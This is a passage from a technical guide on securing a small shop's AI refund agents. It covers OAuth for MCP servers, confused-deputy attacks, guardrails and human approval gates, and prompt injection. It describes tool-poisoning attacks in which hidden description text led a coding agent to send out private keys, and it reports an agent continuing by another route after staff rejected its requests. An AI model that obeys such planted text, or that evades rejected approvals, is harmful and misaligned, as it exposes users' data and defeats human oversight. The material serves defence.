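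Salesloft's investigators found that the intruder had gained access to the company's GitHub account months earlier and had it between March and June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. The intruder later took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into either system or why the tokens were in that environment.

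Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens for Salesforce on August 20. Eight days later, Google warned customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the stolen tokens also covered services including Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

Short expiry times would not have been enough, because the thief also had refresh tokens. Narrower access should have helped more, since a tool for finding sales leads probably doesn't need to export thousands of support cases. With Google Workspace, the thief could reach only the email accounts that companies had connected to Drift, and Google found that the thief had accessed very few of them.

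Krebs on Security also describes "authorization sprawl", a term credited to the security researcher Joshua Wright, in which attackers use legitimate tokens to move from one system to another. They often go undetected because they use only access that somebody has already granted. The shop should therefore keep a list of the outside services that hold tokens for its accounts and how to revoke each token.

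### Getting access to a remote MCP server

Before the refunds agent can track a parcel, the courier's server has to check that the shop is allowed to see it. MCP does this with OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. An *authorization server*, which may belong to the courier or another company, gets the person's consent and issues the tokens that grant this access.

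Authorization is optional in MCP. When a web-based server uses it, the process goes like this:

1. The shop's program sends a request without a token. The courier's server refuses it and returns the address of a document about itself.
2. The program reads that document to find the authorization server, then reads the authorization server's own description.
3. The program identifies itself with a client ID. This can be the web address of a file that describes the program, or an ID that the shop arranged in advance. MCP still allows programs to register automatically, but has deprecated this method.
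4. The program opens a browser, where a member of the shop's staff logs in to the courier's site and approves the access.
5. The authorization server sends the browser back to the program with a single-use code.
6. The program exchanges the code for an access token, which it includes in every later request to the courier's server.

The refusal in step 1 might look like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
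WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.courier.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="parcels:read"
```

In steps 4 and 6, the program must also name the courier's server in a field called `resource`. This ties the token to that server, if the authorization server supports the feature. The courier's server must reject any token issued for a different service.

A technique called PKCE protects the code on its way back. The program makes up a secret, sends a scrambled version of it in step 4, and sends the secret itself in step 6, so someone who intercepts only the code can't exchange it.

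The staff member consents once, when the shop sets up the connection. Her consent covers parcel tracking in general, and she never sees the individual claims, so the shop still has to check that each tracking number belongs to the right order.

The `scope` line lists the permissions the program should request. If the server leaves it out, the program requests every scope in the server's published list. Under the Model Context Protocol, that list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but some servers publish every scope they have, according to the protocol's security guide. A program that only needs to track parcels could then also request permission to cancel them.

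The guide justifies the fallback by saying that a general-purpose client rarely has enough information to choose scopes, so the person giving consent can decide. This works only if she reads the list of permissions carefully and understands the names. The shop, however, knows what its agents need, so it should set the scopes itself if its library allows.

### Asking for more access

Suppose the shop later wants the agent to book collections for broken kettles. The existing token covers only tracking, so the courier's server refuses the call and names the missing scope:

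```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="collections:write"
```

The program should then request a new token with both `parcels:read` and `collections:write`. If it requested only the scope named in the refusal, the new token might no longer work for tracking. The program should also limit its retries, so it doesn't keep asking for access that somebody has denied.

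Adding scopes this way gives the token more permissions over time, and nothing in the process removes them. A shop that already uses separate connections for tools that read and tools that act can give each connection its own token, so the tracking connection never needs more than `parcels:read`.

At the refund desk, no user is at a browser to approve more access when a call fails. A program acting for itself rather than for a user may abandon the request, and the refund agent should do so and leave the case for staff. A request for more access in the middle of a refund could mean the agent is doing something the developer never planned, so a person should find out why before granting it.

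### Checking who issued the code

The July 2026 version of MCP added a check against *mix-up attacks*, in which a program sends one company's code to another. Suppose the shop also connects to a parcel-insurance server that turns out to belong to an attacker, who runs its authorization server as well:

1. The shop's program starts the authorization process with the attacker's server.
2. The attacker redirects the browser to the courier's login page, where a member of staff approves the request.
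3. The courier's authorization server returns a code to the shop's program.
4. The program, which still has the attacker's server on record, sends the code there.
5. The attacker exchanges the code for a token to the shop's courier account.

PKCE doesn't prevent this, because in step 4 the program sends the attacker its secret along with the code.

Under the new rule, the program records the authorization server's address before it opens the browser. The response in step 3 should include a field called `iss`, which identifies the server that issued the code. The two addresses must match character for character, including any slash at the end. In this example, the program would have recorded the attacker's address but received the courier's, so it would stop without sending the code.

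The check works only if the honest server includes `iss`, which the current version of Model Context Protocol recommends but doesn't require. If the field is missing, the program rejects the response only when the server on record has advertised that it sends `iss`. A future version of the protocol is expected to require it.

According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) release-candidate announcement, the change was made because mix-up attacks are more of a danger in MCP, where one client typically connects to many servers. Clients must also store their credentials separately for each authorization server and never use them with another (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation points out that OAuth systems have used these ideas for years. Developers can therefore rely on existing libraries and experience.

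### Why a server may not pass a token on

The courier's server may need help from other services, such as a mapping company that finds addresses. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* forbids the server from forwarding the shop's token when it asks for that help, so the server has to get a separate token for the mapping service.

Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it. If the courier forwarded the shop's token, the mapping company could use it to look up the shop's parcels. So could anyone who broke into the company or found the token in its logs.

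Forwarding also makes the records misleading. The mapping company's logs might list the shop as the caller, although the courier's server sent the request, which would make it hard for an investigator to work out what happened. And if the mapping company relied on the courier to check the token, but the courier only passed it along, neither would have checked it.

### Confused deputies

All these rules guard against a program using its authority for the wrong party. Such a program is called a *confused deputy*, a term from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

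Hardy described an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the debugging output file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

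The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler had authority from both the user and the company, and no way to specify to the operating system which authority to use for each file. Blocking the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files unprotected. The company tried letting the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

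Hardy's answer was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for a file she was allowed to write, instead of typing the file's name. She had no capability for the billing file, so she couldn't have given one to the compiler.

The refunds agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts with the shop's authority over refunds, but a customer supplies the order number. To apply Hardy's idea, the shop's program can create a claim for an order once it has matched that order to the customer, and `issue_refund` can accept only that claim.

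Some MCP servers are proxies for another company's service. Suppose a proxy connects AI applications to a bookkeeping service and uses one client ID with that service for all of them. The shop's accountant approves the proxy once, and the bookkeeping service stores a cookie in her browser so she doesn't have to approve it again.

An attacker then registers his own program with the proxy and sends her a link. When she clicks it, the bookkeeping service finds the cookie, recognizes the proxy's ID and skips the consent page. The proxy sends the resulting code to the attacker's program, which can now use the bookkeeping service in her name, although she approved only the proxy.

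To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol requires such a proxy to show its own consent page for each new program before contacting the other service. The page must name the program, the access it requests and the address that will receive the code. The proxy must also reject any request whose return address differs from the registered one.

When delegation is turned on, the correspondence agent may be able to use the refunds agent's authority by sending it a text request. "The manager has approved this" looks the same whether a manager wrote it, the model made it up or a customer slipped it into a message. The refunds agent should be able to act only on a claim that exists in the shop's records, and a developer can test this by sending it forged approvals.

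### Carrying authority along a chain of agents

At a single shop, the program can look up the claim and any approval in the shop's records. This is harder when a request passes through agents from several teams or companies, because no single program has all the records.

*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes attaching cryptographic proof to every request. Each agent and tool gets its own pair of keys, and the sender signs the request's arguments together with the identifier of the governing policy. Before acting, the receiver verifies the signature, confirms that nobody has swapped the policy and checks that the request complies with it.

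An agent that delegates work sends a signed token naming both agents, the permitted actions and an expiry time. The permissions can only get narrower along the way:

delegated access = what the delegator grants ∩ what the delegate already has

The symbol ∩ means that the result includes only what both sides allow. Suppose a head of customer service lets the refunds agent issue refunds of up to $500, but the agent's own policy allows only $200. The limit is then $200. If the agent passes the job to another agent with a limit of $50, the limit drops to $50.

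A policy can also require signed proof that an earlier step ran, such as `lookup_order` before `issue_refund`. In the paper's CrewAI example, a database tool accepts calls only from an agent with a signed "researcher" role. It rejects any call from the writer agent, regardless of what that agent's model outputs.

The delay is small. Signing takes about 0.1 milliseconds and checking slightly less, and the full check of a local tool call stays under a millisecond. Optional checks by a language model add 150 to 500 milliseconds. The larger cost is in building and running the system:

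- Each framework needs an adapter of 200 to 500 lines of code.
- Somebody has to write the policies. A missing policy adds no restrictions, so an oversight can leave access open.
- All the agents depend on central services that store the keys, policies and logs. An attacker who controlled those could change the rules.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system blocked every attack in 174 test cases without blocking any legitimate request. But they wrote the tests themselves, and Rajagopalan's company builds the system. The 174 cases also come from just 18 attack variants, repeated across frameworks and settings.

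A valid signature doesn't make a request sensible. If a customer's message persuades the refunds agent to pay a false claim for $150, the agent will sign the request correctly and the policy will allow it. Signed delegation would add little to the refund desk, which has three agents in one shop. It makes more sense where the agents belong to companies that don't trust each other's records.

There is no settled standard for agents' credentials and access. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They suggest building on existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, a system for issuing identities to running programs. The paper is most detailed in its questions, which include whether an agent's identity should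 be permanent or last for one task, how to tie an agent's action to a person's approval, and how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

*Least privilege* is the rule that each component gets only the access its task needs. The rule is much easier to apply to the refund desk, where the shop knows every step in advance, than to a general assistant.

The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November 2026, NIST's project to demonstrate working solutions was still being planned. It will start with agents inside organizations and leave aside those from untrusted outside sources. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to a separate NIST request about agent security widely agreed that established security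 principles still apply but need adapting.

### The refund desk's permissions

The shop can apply least privilege with one row for each action. The scope names are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Role | Action | Scope of the credential | Check on every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Read a message | `messages:read` | It is the message that started this run |
| Refunds | Look up an order | `orders:read` | The order belongs to the customer who wrote |
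| Refunds | Track a parcel | `parcels:read`, at the courier's server only | The tracking number comes from that order |
| Refunds | Issue a refund | `refunds:create` | The order exists and belongs to her; the amount is at most $200 and at most what she paid minus earlier refunds; the day's total stays under its cap |
| Correspondence | Send an email | `email:send` | The program fills in the customer's address |

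No agent may take an action that isn't in the table, such as changing an order, exporting customer records or booking a collection. The shop should add a row and decide on the check before it requests the scope if it later wants an agent to book collections.

The daily cap is new. With a limit of $200 on each refund that staff haven't approved, the 376 smaller claims could still cost the shop a lot in one day:

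376 × $200 = $75,200

Payouts would reach $75,200 only if the agent approved every claim at the maximum, on orders large enough to allow it. This is unlikely, but a misread policy or a faulty update could cause many wrong decisions at once, and each payment would still pass its own checks. The total also depends on the number of claims, so twice as many claims would double the possible payout.

Suppose the average refund in this group is $40. Refunds then total about $15,000 on an ordinary day, and a daily cap of $20,000 leaves room for a busy day while cutting the worst case by almost three quarters. Once the total reaches the cap, the program sends further claims to staff. Some honest customers will have to wait, for example if a whole batch of kettles is faulty, but staff would want to know about that anyway.

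The cap has to cover all copies of the refunds agent together. If two copies both read a total of $19,900 and each paid $90, the shop would end up at $20,080. The program should therefore reserve the money before paying, which takes one new line in `issue_refund`:

```python
def issue_refund(order, amount, claim_id):
    check_limits(order, amount)
    daily_budget.reserve(claim_id, amount)  # error if over the cap
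    ...  # then pay with the claim's request key, as before
```

`reserve` has to check the total and add to it in a single step, so that no other copy can act in between. It also stores the claim number, so a run that restarts after a crash doesn't count the same refund twice.

None of these checks would stop a thief who stole the payment key and contacted the provider directly, as the Drift thief did with Salesforce, so the key itself needs limits. The shop should ask its provider for a key that can only issue refunds, with a daily maximum enforced by the provider if possible.

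## Placing automatic checks and human approvals before tool calls

Permissions limit what the refunds agent can do, but some permitted actions still need to be decided case by case. For example, a $350 refund should go through only if a staff member agrees. Developers can control these actions in two ways. A *guardrail* is an automatic check on an agent's input, output or tool call that can stop the run. An *approval gate* is a point where the run pauses until a person accepts, edits or rejects a tool call.

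### Where a check can sit

| Position | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| The user's input | A request the agent should never start on | Anything that arrives later through a tool |
| The proposed tool call | The action, before it happens | A plausible call based on a false claim |
| The tool's result | Private data or hostile text on its way to the model | Whatever the tool has already done |
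| The final answer | An improper or badly formed reply | Refunds and emails from earlier in the run |

Checking the first agent's input or the last agent's final answer does little for the refund desk. The triage agent's input is only a message number, and the customer's text arrives later as the result of `read_message`. The correspondence agent's final answer is a line for the shop's log, written after the email has already gone out through `send_email`. Checking a proposed tool call is more useful because the program has the exact order and amount, and the call has not yet run.

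Even then, the call may not contain enough to judge it by, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Suppose the refunds agent splits a $350 refund into two of $175. Each is under $200, and together they don't exceed what the customer paid, so both would pass the checks described so far. The rule has to count earlier refunds on the same order:

```python
def needs_staff(order, amount):
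    return amount + refunded_so_far(order) > 200
```

If the model requests both refunds in one turn, the framework may check both against this rule before paying either. `issue_refund` should therefore enforce the rule too, and count the first refund before it checks the second.

### Guardrails in the OpenAI Agents SDK

The Agents SDK has input guardrails for the user's input, output guardrails for the final answer, and tool guardrails that check a tool's arguments before it runs or its result afterwards. A tool guardrail can let the call through, skip it and send the model a message instead, or stop the whole run with an error.

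According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output. In the handoff version of the refund desk, an input guardrail on the refunds agent would never run, because triage always comes first. In the fixed sequence, the same guardrail runs because the program starts each agent in a separate run, which makes each one the first agent in its own chain. A developer who switches from the sequence to handoffs could lose the check without seeing an error.

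Tool guardrails apply no matter which agent makes the call. But OpenAI says they don't cover handoffs, tools that run on OpenAI's servers, or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and patching files. An agent used as a tool has no direct setting for them either. Arcjet, a vendor comparing its own product with the SDK, notes that tools from a local MCP server can have guardrails but hosted MCP tools can't. This is another reason for the shop to keep its connection to the courier local.

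A guardrail can also have its condition backwards. Sample code in OpenAI's *Guardrails* includes a "Math Homework Guardrail" that stops the run when the message is *not* math homework. The company's other guide has the condition right. Developers can find such mistakes by testing each guardrail with one message that should pass and one that shouldn't.

### How a tool can act before a guardrail finishes

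By default, an input guardrail runs in parallel with the agent to save time. Suppose the refunds agent in the fixed sequence has one that uses a second model to look for signs of fraud in the customer's message. With invented timings, a run could go like this:

```text
0.0 s   guardrail and refunds agent start together
1.2 s   agent calls lookup_order
2.6 s   agent calls issue_refund, and the provider returns $38
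4.0 s   guardrail reports fraud and stops the run
```

The guardrail gave the right answer, but the shop has already lost $38. The run also stopped before returning a decision, so the shop has no record of one to pass to the correspondence agent.

Setting `run_in_parallel=False` makes the agent wait for the guardrail, which would add four seconds to each run. A customer waiting for an email wouldn't notice the delay. Running the two in parallel makes more sense for a live chat, provided that the agent's early tool calls only read data. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1* lists a fix that stops a streamed run from executing more tools once a guardrail is known to have triggered, but such a fix can't reverse a payment that has already been made.

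### A $350 refund from proposal to decision

In the Agents SDK, a tool's `needs_approval` setting can be `True`, or a function that decides for each call:

```python
async def review(_ctx, params, _call_id):
    return needs_staff(params["order"], params["amount"])

@function_tool(needs_approval=review)
async def issue_refund(order: int, amount: float) -> str:
    ...
```

Until now, the refunds agent's instructions told it to refer claims over $200 to staff. The shop changes them so that the agent proposes the refund and the program asks for approval. A customer then writes that her $350 coffee machine leaks:

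1. The model returns `issue_refund` with order 5203 and the amount 350.
2. The SDK calls `review`, which returns true. The SDK records a pending approval and doesn't run the tool.
3. At the end of the turn, the run returns a list of `interruptions` and its state. Nothing has reached the payment provider.
4. The shop's program saves the state in a database and adds the case to the staff queue. It also holds back the correspondence agent, which has no decision to write about yet.
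5. Two hours later, a member of staff opens the case and approves it.
6. The program loads the state, marks the request as approved and resumes the run with the agent that started it. `issue_refund` runs, the provider pays $350, and the agent returns its decision.

`issue_refund` should allow a refund above its $200 limit only if the shop's records hold a staff approval for the same order and amount. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs. The function should also run its other checks after the approval, because a colleague might have refunded the customer by phone during those two hours.

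If the staff member rejects the request, she can send the model a message, such as "Ask for a photo of the leak first." The SDK's approval flow has no edit option, so to pay $300 instead she would reject the call, give the new amount and wait for another proposal. She could also approve the tool for the rest of the run, but later refunds in that run would then skip review, so the shop should leave that option off her screen.

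According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the pause also works after a handoff or inside an agent used as a tool, and the approval request appears on the outermost run. The saved state includes the application's own data, so developers should keep secrets out of it. If a run might stay paused through a software update, the program should store a version number with the state so that it can resume the run with the code that created that state.

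### LangChain's approval middleware

LangChain handles approvals with middleware, which is code that runs at set points in the loop. Here is the same rule:

```python
def review(request):
    args = request.tool_call["args"]
    return needs_staff(args["order"], args["amount"])

HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(
    interrupt_mode="per_call",
    interrupt_on={"issue_refund": {
        "allowed_decisions": ["approve", "edit", "reject"],
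        "when": review}})
```

With `edit`, the staff member can change 350 to 300 herself before the tool runs. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* advises keeping edits small, because a large change can lead the model to reconsider its approach and call the tool again. A fourth decision, `respond`, lets a person supply the tool's result. It is unsuitable for refusing a refund, because the model would receive the refusal as a successful result.

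The middleware needs a checkpointer so that the program can restore the conversation and the pending call when the answer arrives. A checkpointer that saves to a database is preferable because the program may restart before then.

The `when` function runs again when the agent resumes, and it must return the same value both times. If it returns false the second time, the tool runs and LangChain ignores the reviewer's decision, even a rejection. Suppose the shop also wants staff to approve every refund once the day's total passes $15,000, and puts that rule in `when`. A $90 refund pauses at 5 p.m., and someone rejects it the next morning. By then the day's total has reset to zero, so `when` returns false and the shop pays the refund anyway. Saving the first result with the claim and reusing it would prevent this.

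In the per-call mode used above, each call waits for its own answer. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents but warns of a risk in answering several requests together. If one answer is invalid, the tools for the other requests may run even though those requests still appear as pending. Answering them again runs the tools twice. The request key from the crash example would prevent a second payment here too.

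### CrewAI's human feedback and hooks

CrewAI has three features that involve a person, and only one of them sits in front of a tool call.

The oldest option is a task setting, `human_input`. According to CrewAI's *Human input on execution*, when this setting is on, the agent asks for input before it gives its final answer. The refunds agent may already have paid the refund by then.

In flows, `@human_feedback` shows a person a step's output after the step has run. It can control payments if the step only proposes them. The shop would take `issue_refund` away from the refunds agent, have the agent return an order and an amount, and have a later step in the flow issue the refund after approval. This is a good design in any framework because the agent has no tool that moves money.

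CrewAI's *Human Feedback in Flows* describes how a flow turns a reviewer's reply into a decision. If the reply exactly matches one of the developer's options, such as `approved`, the flow uses it directly. A language model interprets anything else, including `Approved` with a capital letter. If the reviewer answers a request to pay $350 with "Fine, but only $300", the model could easily classify the reply as approval, and the flow would pay $350. Buttons that send the exact words would avoid this.

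The developer can also set the outcome that applies when a reviewer presses Enter without typing. CrewAI recommends a safe choice such as `needs_revision`, but one of its examples uses `approved`. Another option, `learn=True`, has a model rewrite the output using lessons from past feedback before the reviewer reads it. The reviewer approves the new version while the flow's state still holds the old one, so a payment step that reads the amount from the state could pay a figure nobody approved. The shop should leave `learn` off for refunds.

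The third feature, a hook, runs just before a tool call and can block it:

```python
@before_tool_call(tools=["issue_refund"])
def ask_staff(context):
    args = context.tool_input
    if needs_staff(args["order"], args["amount"]):
        reply = context.request_human_input(
            prompt="Approve this refund?",
            default_message=str(args))
        return reply == "yes"     # False blocks the call
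```

This version asks for approval in the terminal, so it doesn't suit a desk whose runs nobody watches. It can also let a refund through without approval. If the amount arrives as the text `"350"` instead of a number, Python can't add it to the earlier refunds and raises an error. CrewAI's *Execution hooks* explains that the framework ignores any error from a hook except its own `HookAborted`, so that a faulty hook can't crash a run. A hook that controls payments should therefore catch its own errors and block the call. CrewAI's *Tool Call Hooks* includes an error handler that catches the error and then allows the call, so developers should be careful about copying it.

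### What runs without approval by default

All three frameworks run an ordinary function tool as soon as the model calls it, unless the developer adds a control.

| | Agents SDK | LangChain | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` with no extra settings | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| How to require approval | `needs_approval` on the tool | Middleware plus a checkpointer | A hook, or a reviewed step before payment |
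| If nobody answers | The run stays paused | The call stays pending | Depends on how the developer collects the answer |
| What can defeat the control | Approving a tool for the rest of the run | A `when` rule that changes its answer | An ordinary error in the hook |

The default makes sense for a library because its makers can't know which of a developer's functions are dangerous. But a developer who copies a short example and adds a payment tool gets no approval step, only the checks inside the tool.

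Coding assistants are finished products, so their makers can choose more cautious defaults. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic switched new sessions on most of its plans to an automatic check, largely because of how users had been answering those prompts.

The developer also has to decide what happens when nobody replies. For security work, OpenAI advises developers to *fail closed*, so the action doesn't go ahead if the review times out. CrewAI's paid email-based review system for flows can send an automatic response when nobody answers in time. For a $350 refund, that response should keep the case in the queue.

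### What the approver needs to see

The SDK's interruption contains the agent's name, the tool's name and its arguments. That is enough to identify the call but not to judge it. The shop's program should build the approval screen from its own records:

```text
Refund:      $350.00 to the customer's original card
Order 5203:  coffee machine, paid $350.00, delivered 1 December
Earlier refunds on this order:  none
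Source:      message 8821, sent by the owner of the order
Customer:    "Water comes out of the base every time I use it."
After approval:  the shop can't easily take the money back
```

The refund line shows the exact arguments that will reach the payment provider. The source line matters because the same call could come from a customer's complaint, a mistake by triage or an instruction hidden in a message. The staff member should be able to open the original message with one click.

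An agent's summary can't replace these facts. A summary such as "Customer is owed a full refund for a faulty machine" may repeat a false claim. An attacker who controls what the agent writes could make a dangerous request look routine, or pad it so that the important part falls below the edge of the window. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit people's tendency to trust automated advice.

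Anthropic found that an agent's account of its own work can mislead an automatic reviewer too. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether the agent's actions may proceed. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Adding those made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A person at the refund desk, however, needs some tool results, since the order record and the complaint are the evidence.

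Raw arguments can also be too technical to help the reviewer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Missing or uninformative user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` permits whatever code the script contains. Refunds are easier to explain than scripts, since "$350 to the customer's original card" fully describes the effect.

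### The time approvals take

At one minute per request, approving every refund would take:

400 × 1 minute = 400 minutes = 6 hours 40 minutes a day

At one minute each, approving only the 24 above $200 would take 24 minutes, while approving all 400 would need nearly a full-time employee. One minute is an optimistic estimate if she reads the complaint and compares it with the order. At three minutes each, the 24 would take 72 minutes and all 400 would take 20 hours.

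Customers can also wait longer than the minute a review takes. A request that arrives just after the staff member goes home may sit in the queue overnight. If only requests above $200 need approval, 376 of the 400 customers avoid that delay.

### How carefully people review requests

Most of the data on approvals comes from coding agents, and it's discouraging. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, then 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

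Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

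The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also makes the product that the study favours. Even so, the decline within sessions is hard to dismiss, and it matters for the refund desk. At one minute each, someone approving all 400 refunds would pass the 50th within the first hour, while someone approving only 24 would never reach it. Staff who review refunds for a living may do better than the testers at any given point, but these studies didn't measure that.

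People seem to pay more attention when a decision matters. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans when asked to approve them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The shop could therefore ask staff to approve a whole claim at once, rather than the order lookup, the refund and the email separately.

Besides fatigue, conflicting goals can lead to poor reviews. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users have to pursue their own goal while judging each of the agent's steps. A programmer who wants her code finished has a reason to click "approve". An employee who only reviews refunds doesn't have the same conflict, unless her manager judges her by how fast she empties the queue.

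An agent may also keep pursuing a goal after a person rejects its request. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described refusing several requests, after which the agent carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. At the refund desk, an agent might propose a $190 refund after a staff member rejects one for $350. The program should send every later proposal on that claim to the same staff member, whatever the amount.

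### Asking less often

The simplest response to fatigue is to ask for approval only on risky calls. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and shows how sending a person more actions to review can make the outcome worse. This result comes from modelling rather than a test of real reviewers, but it agrees with the decline Anthropic measured. The Singapore report describes how OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, varies its controls with the level of risk. Operator asks for approval before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

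Rules written in advance don't help much if they leave every decision for later. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which participants wrote their own rules before the run. This blocked fewer excessive actions than asking people during the run without such rules. Agents carried out 148 excessive actions under the participants' rules, and users had approved 133 of them. Of the 140 rules, 114 required the agent to ask, and only 26 settled anything in advance. In that study, a flat ban on using private data would have blocked all the excessive uses and none of the necessary ones. The shop should likewise forbid what it never wants, such as exporting customer records, and require approval only for actions it might allow.

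An automatic classifier avoids the problem of human fatigue, but it also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic considers the classifier an improvement for people who had switched off all permission prompts, but arguably worse for people who check each action carefully. The company still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

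Claude Code's classifier can also compare each action with what a trusted user asked for. That comparison wouldn't catch false claims at the refund desk, because the shop's customers are strangers, and when one lies, the refund that the agent proposes still matches the request. Code and staff can judge refunds better. A classifier would be more useful as a tool guardrail on `send_email`, where it could look for promises that the shop hasn't made. Ordinary code does that badly, and holding a few harmless emails for staff to review would cause little trouble.

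Making actions reversible can remove the need for prior approval. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside a project without consulting the classifier, because version control keeps the old copy. The refund desk could hold each refund under $200, along with its confirmation email, for two hours before sending it to the payment provider. Staff could then cancel the whole batch if, say, 40 claims for the same kettle arrived in an hour. But the delay makes customers wait longer, so it is useful only if a program or a person looks for such patterns during those two hours.

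## Handling instructions hidden in tool results and messages

Guardrails and approval gates act on calls that a model has already proposed, but many bad calls start earlier, with something the agent read. At the refund desk, `read_message` returns whatever a stranger typed, which may include a prompt injection. This section covers how such text reaches the agents, how well models and filters resist it, and how to set up the desk to limit the harm when they fail.

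### Why models confuse data with instructions

A program can send a database the command and the customer's name separately, so the database treats the name as data even if it looks like a command. A language model instead receives the developer's instructions, the task and everything the agent has read so far as a single sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but the model treats the parts differently only because it was trained to, and it sometimes gets this wrong. Willison writes that models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens".

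A customer service agent can't ignore every request in a customer's message, because its job is to handle requests like "please refund my kettle". *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sends its owner's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who emails it a command to send the calendar learns only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed, but one who also gets it to send a password-reset code learns something that no genuine request would have revealed.

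Dongol therefore compares each agent with an imaginary copy that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. An injection causes a leak only if it reveals something the attacker couldn't have learned from the copy.

### The routes into a team of agents

| Route | Example at the refund desk | Who could have written the text |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, messages and other tool results | A complaint with extra instructions at the end | Any customer |
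| Tool descriptions | The courier's description of `track_parcel` | The courier, or someone who broke into its server |
| Tool definitions changed after approval | The same description, rewritten a month later | The same people |
| Stored memory | A note about a customer that later runs read | Anyone whose words ended up in the note |
| Messages from other agents | Triage's report to the refunds agent | Anyone whose text triage has read |

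Some hostile text sits in records that look like the shop's own. If the checkout page has a box for a gift message, and `lookup_order` returns that message with the order, a customer can get text to the refunds agent without sending an email. Hostile text saved in memory is harder to clean up, because it can affect a new run long after somebody has deleted the original message.

### Hostile and altered tool descriptions

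Whoever writes a tool's description can use it to try to steer the model. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated this with Cursor, a coding agent. The researchers built an MCP server with a tool that supposedly added two numbers, and hid instructions in the tool's description. Cursor followed them, reading the user's private keys and sending them to the server in an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window didn't show the full argument.

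In a second test, the researchers connected a hostile server alongside a trusted one that sent email. The hostile server's description contained false rules about the trusted email tool, and the agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The agent never had to call the hostile tool, so an approval gate on the hostile server's tools would have missed this attack. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out more generally that MCP servers can influence a model before it calls any of their tools.

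HOL's *MCP Tool Poisoning* reports results from MCPTox, a benchmark with hostile versions of 353 real tools from 45 servers. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 models, and 72.8% against the most vulnerable one. More capable models were often easier to fool, apparently because they follow instructions more reliably. These results may not hold for the newest models, whose makers have trained them more to resist injections.

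A server can also change a description after a developer has approved it. Invariant Labs recommends *pinning*, which means storing a fingerprint of the approved definition and comparing it each time the tool loads:

```python
def check_definition(tool):
    text = json.dumps([tool.name, tool.description, tool.schema],
                      sort_keys=True)
    if sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest() != APPROVED[tool.name]:
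        raise DefinitionChanged(tool.name)
```

If the courier corrects a spelling mistake, this check stops the tool from loading until a developer has read the new version. That is little work for a shop that uses one outside tool, but it would be a nuisance for a company that uses hundreds.

The shop can avoid most of this by wrapping `track_parcel` in its own function and writing the description itself, so the courier's description never reaches the model. Neither method controls what the courier's server returns when the tool runs, so the function should also reduce the result to a date and one of a few fixed statuses, such as "delivered" or "in transit".

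### What a team of agents adds to the risk

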